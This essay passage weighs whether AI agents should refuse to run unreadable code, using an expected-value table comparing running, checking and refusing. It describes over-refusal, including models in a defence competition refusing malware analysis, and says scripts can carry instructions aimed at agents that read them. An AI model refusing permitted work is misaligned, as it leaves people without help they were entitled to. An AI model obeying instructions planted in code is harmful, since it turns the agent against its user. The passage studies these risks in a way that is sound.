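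Agents constantly run programs they have not read, including compilers, web browsers and the Python interpreter, most of which come as machine code. An agent that refused all of them could do almost nothing, so in practice the rule has to be that an agent should not run unreadable code from a source it has no reason to trust. Trust in the source is also an imperfect sign of safety, because attackers misuse programs signed by Microsoft, and many of the malicious downloads in the 2014 survey had valid signatures.

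Refusing would also block the legitimate uses of packing and bundling described earlier. Some developers cannot share a readable version because a licence forbids it.

Another objection to the rule is that harmful code is often readable. A single plain command can delete a user's documents, and most of the malicious skills in one survey contained no obfuscated code. The rule would stop none of these. If agents adopted it widely, more attackers would probably write plain code, just as some kept entropy low once detectors began to measure it.

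That would still be some gain, since a readable attack is easier to examine, but only if the agent understood what it read. In Wyss and colleagues' tests, malicious updates that looked ordinary got past language models more easily than heavily obfuscated ones. An agent that treated readable code as safe could be worse off than one with no rule.

How much these objections matter depends on the possible damage and on whether the agent can check the code. Let p be the probability that a script is malicious, and let the benefit of running a harmless script be 1. D is the damage from running a malicious one, measured in the same units. A check costs c, wrongly stops a share f of harmless scripts and misses a share m of malicious ones. The expected values are:

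Refuse = 0

Run = (1 − p) − pD

Check first = (1 − p)(1 − f) − pmD − c

The earlier invented example gave an obfuscated script a 1.2% chance of being malicious. Suppose that a check costs a tenth of the script's benefit, wrongly stops 2% of harmless scripts and misses 5% of malicious ones:

| Damage from a malicious script | Run at once | Check first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0 |
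| 50 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −10.9 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −117.7 | −5.1 | 0 |

If the script could do little damage, the agent should run it. Checking is best in the middle two rows. Refusing is best only when the damage would be so great that even a 5% miss rate leaves too much risk. An agent with no way to check should refuse above the earlier threshold of about 83. If the check missed half of all malicious scripts, refusing would be best in the third row as well.

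A blanket rule against running unreadable code makes most sense for agents with powerful permissions and no sandbox. It also makes sense as a default that the user can override by supplying the source code or moving the work somewhere isolated. An agent that can do these things itself turns down too much useful work if it refuses at once.

The argument also applies only to running code. Decoding or explaining a script does not run it. The script may still contain instructions aimed at the agent, so it is wise to limit the agent's permissions while it reads. The models in the student cyber defence competition often refused to help with malware analysis, but the danger of running unverifiable code does not justify refusing to explain it.
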